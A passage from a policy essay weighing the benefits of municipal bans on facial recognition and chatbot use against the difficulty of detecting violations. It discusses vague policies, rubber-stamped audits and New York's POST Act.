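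Some defenders of bans would argue that a ban doesn't need to prove anything about use. A ban creates liability and gives people grounds for complaint. Somerville's ordinance lets residents sue over a violation, and Secure Justice could not have brought its case against San Francisco without that city's ordinance. An office worker whose manager tells her to put client files into a chatbot can point to the policy and refuse. A ban also records what a community considers unacceptable. A council can reasonably pass a ban for these benefits even if it expects some officers to break it.

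But most of these benefits also depend on somebody finding out that a policy was broken. A resident can't sue over a face search she never hears about. The worker who refuses an order is an exception, because she knows about the breach before it happens.

An organisation that expects an audit against its own policy has a reason to write a vague one, because auditors can't show that it broke a rule with no clear standard. Meyer and Rowan's theory also suggests that managers will produce whatever paperwork auditors count, so supervisors may sign every face search without looking at the faces. Laws can limit the vagueness by prescribing what a policy must contain, as New York tried to do with the POST Act, and auditors can expose empty signatures by repeating the checks themselves. Neither remedy is complete. New York's police published a policy that largely satisfied the act in 2022, but readers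 still learned very little from it about how officers used the software.
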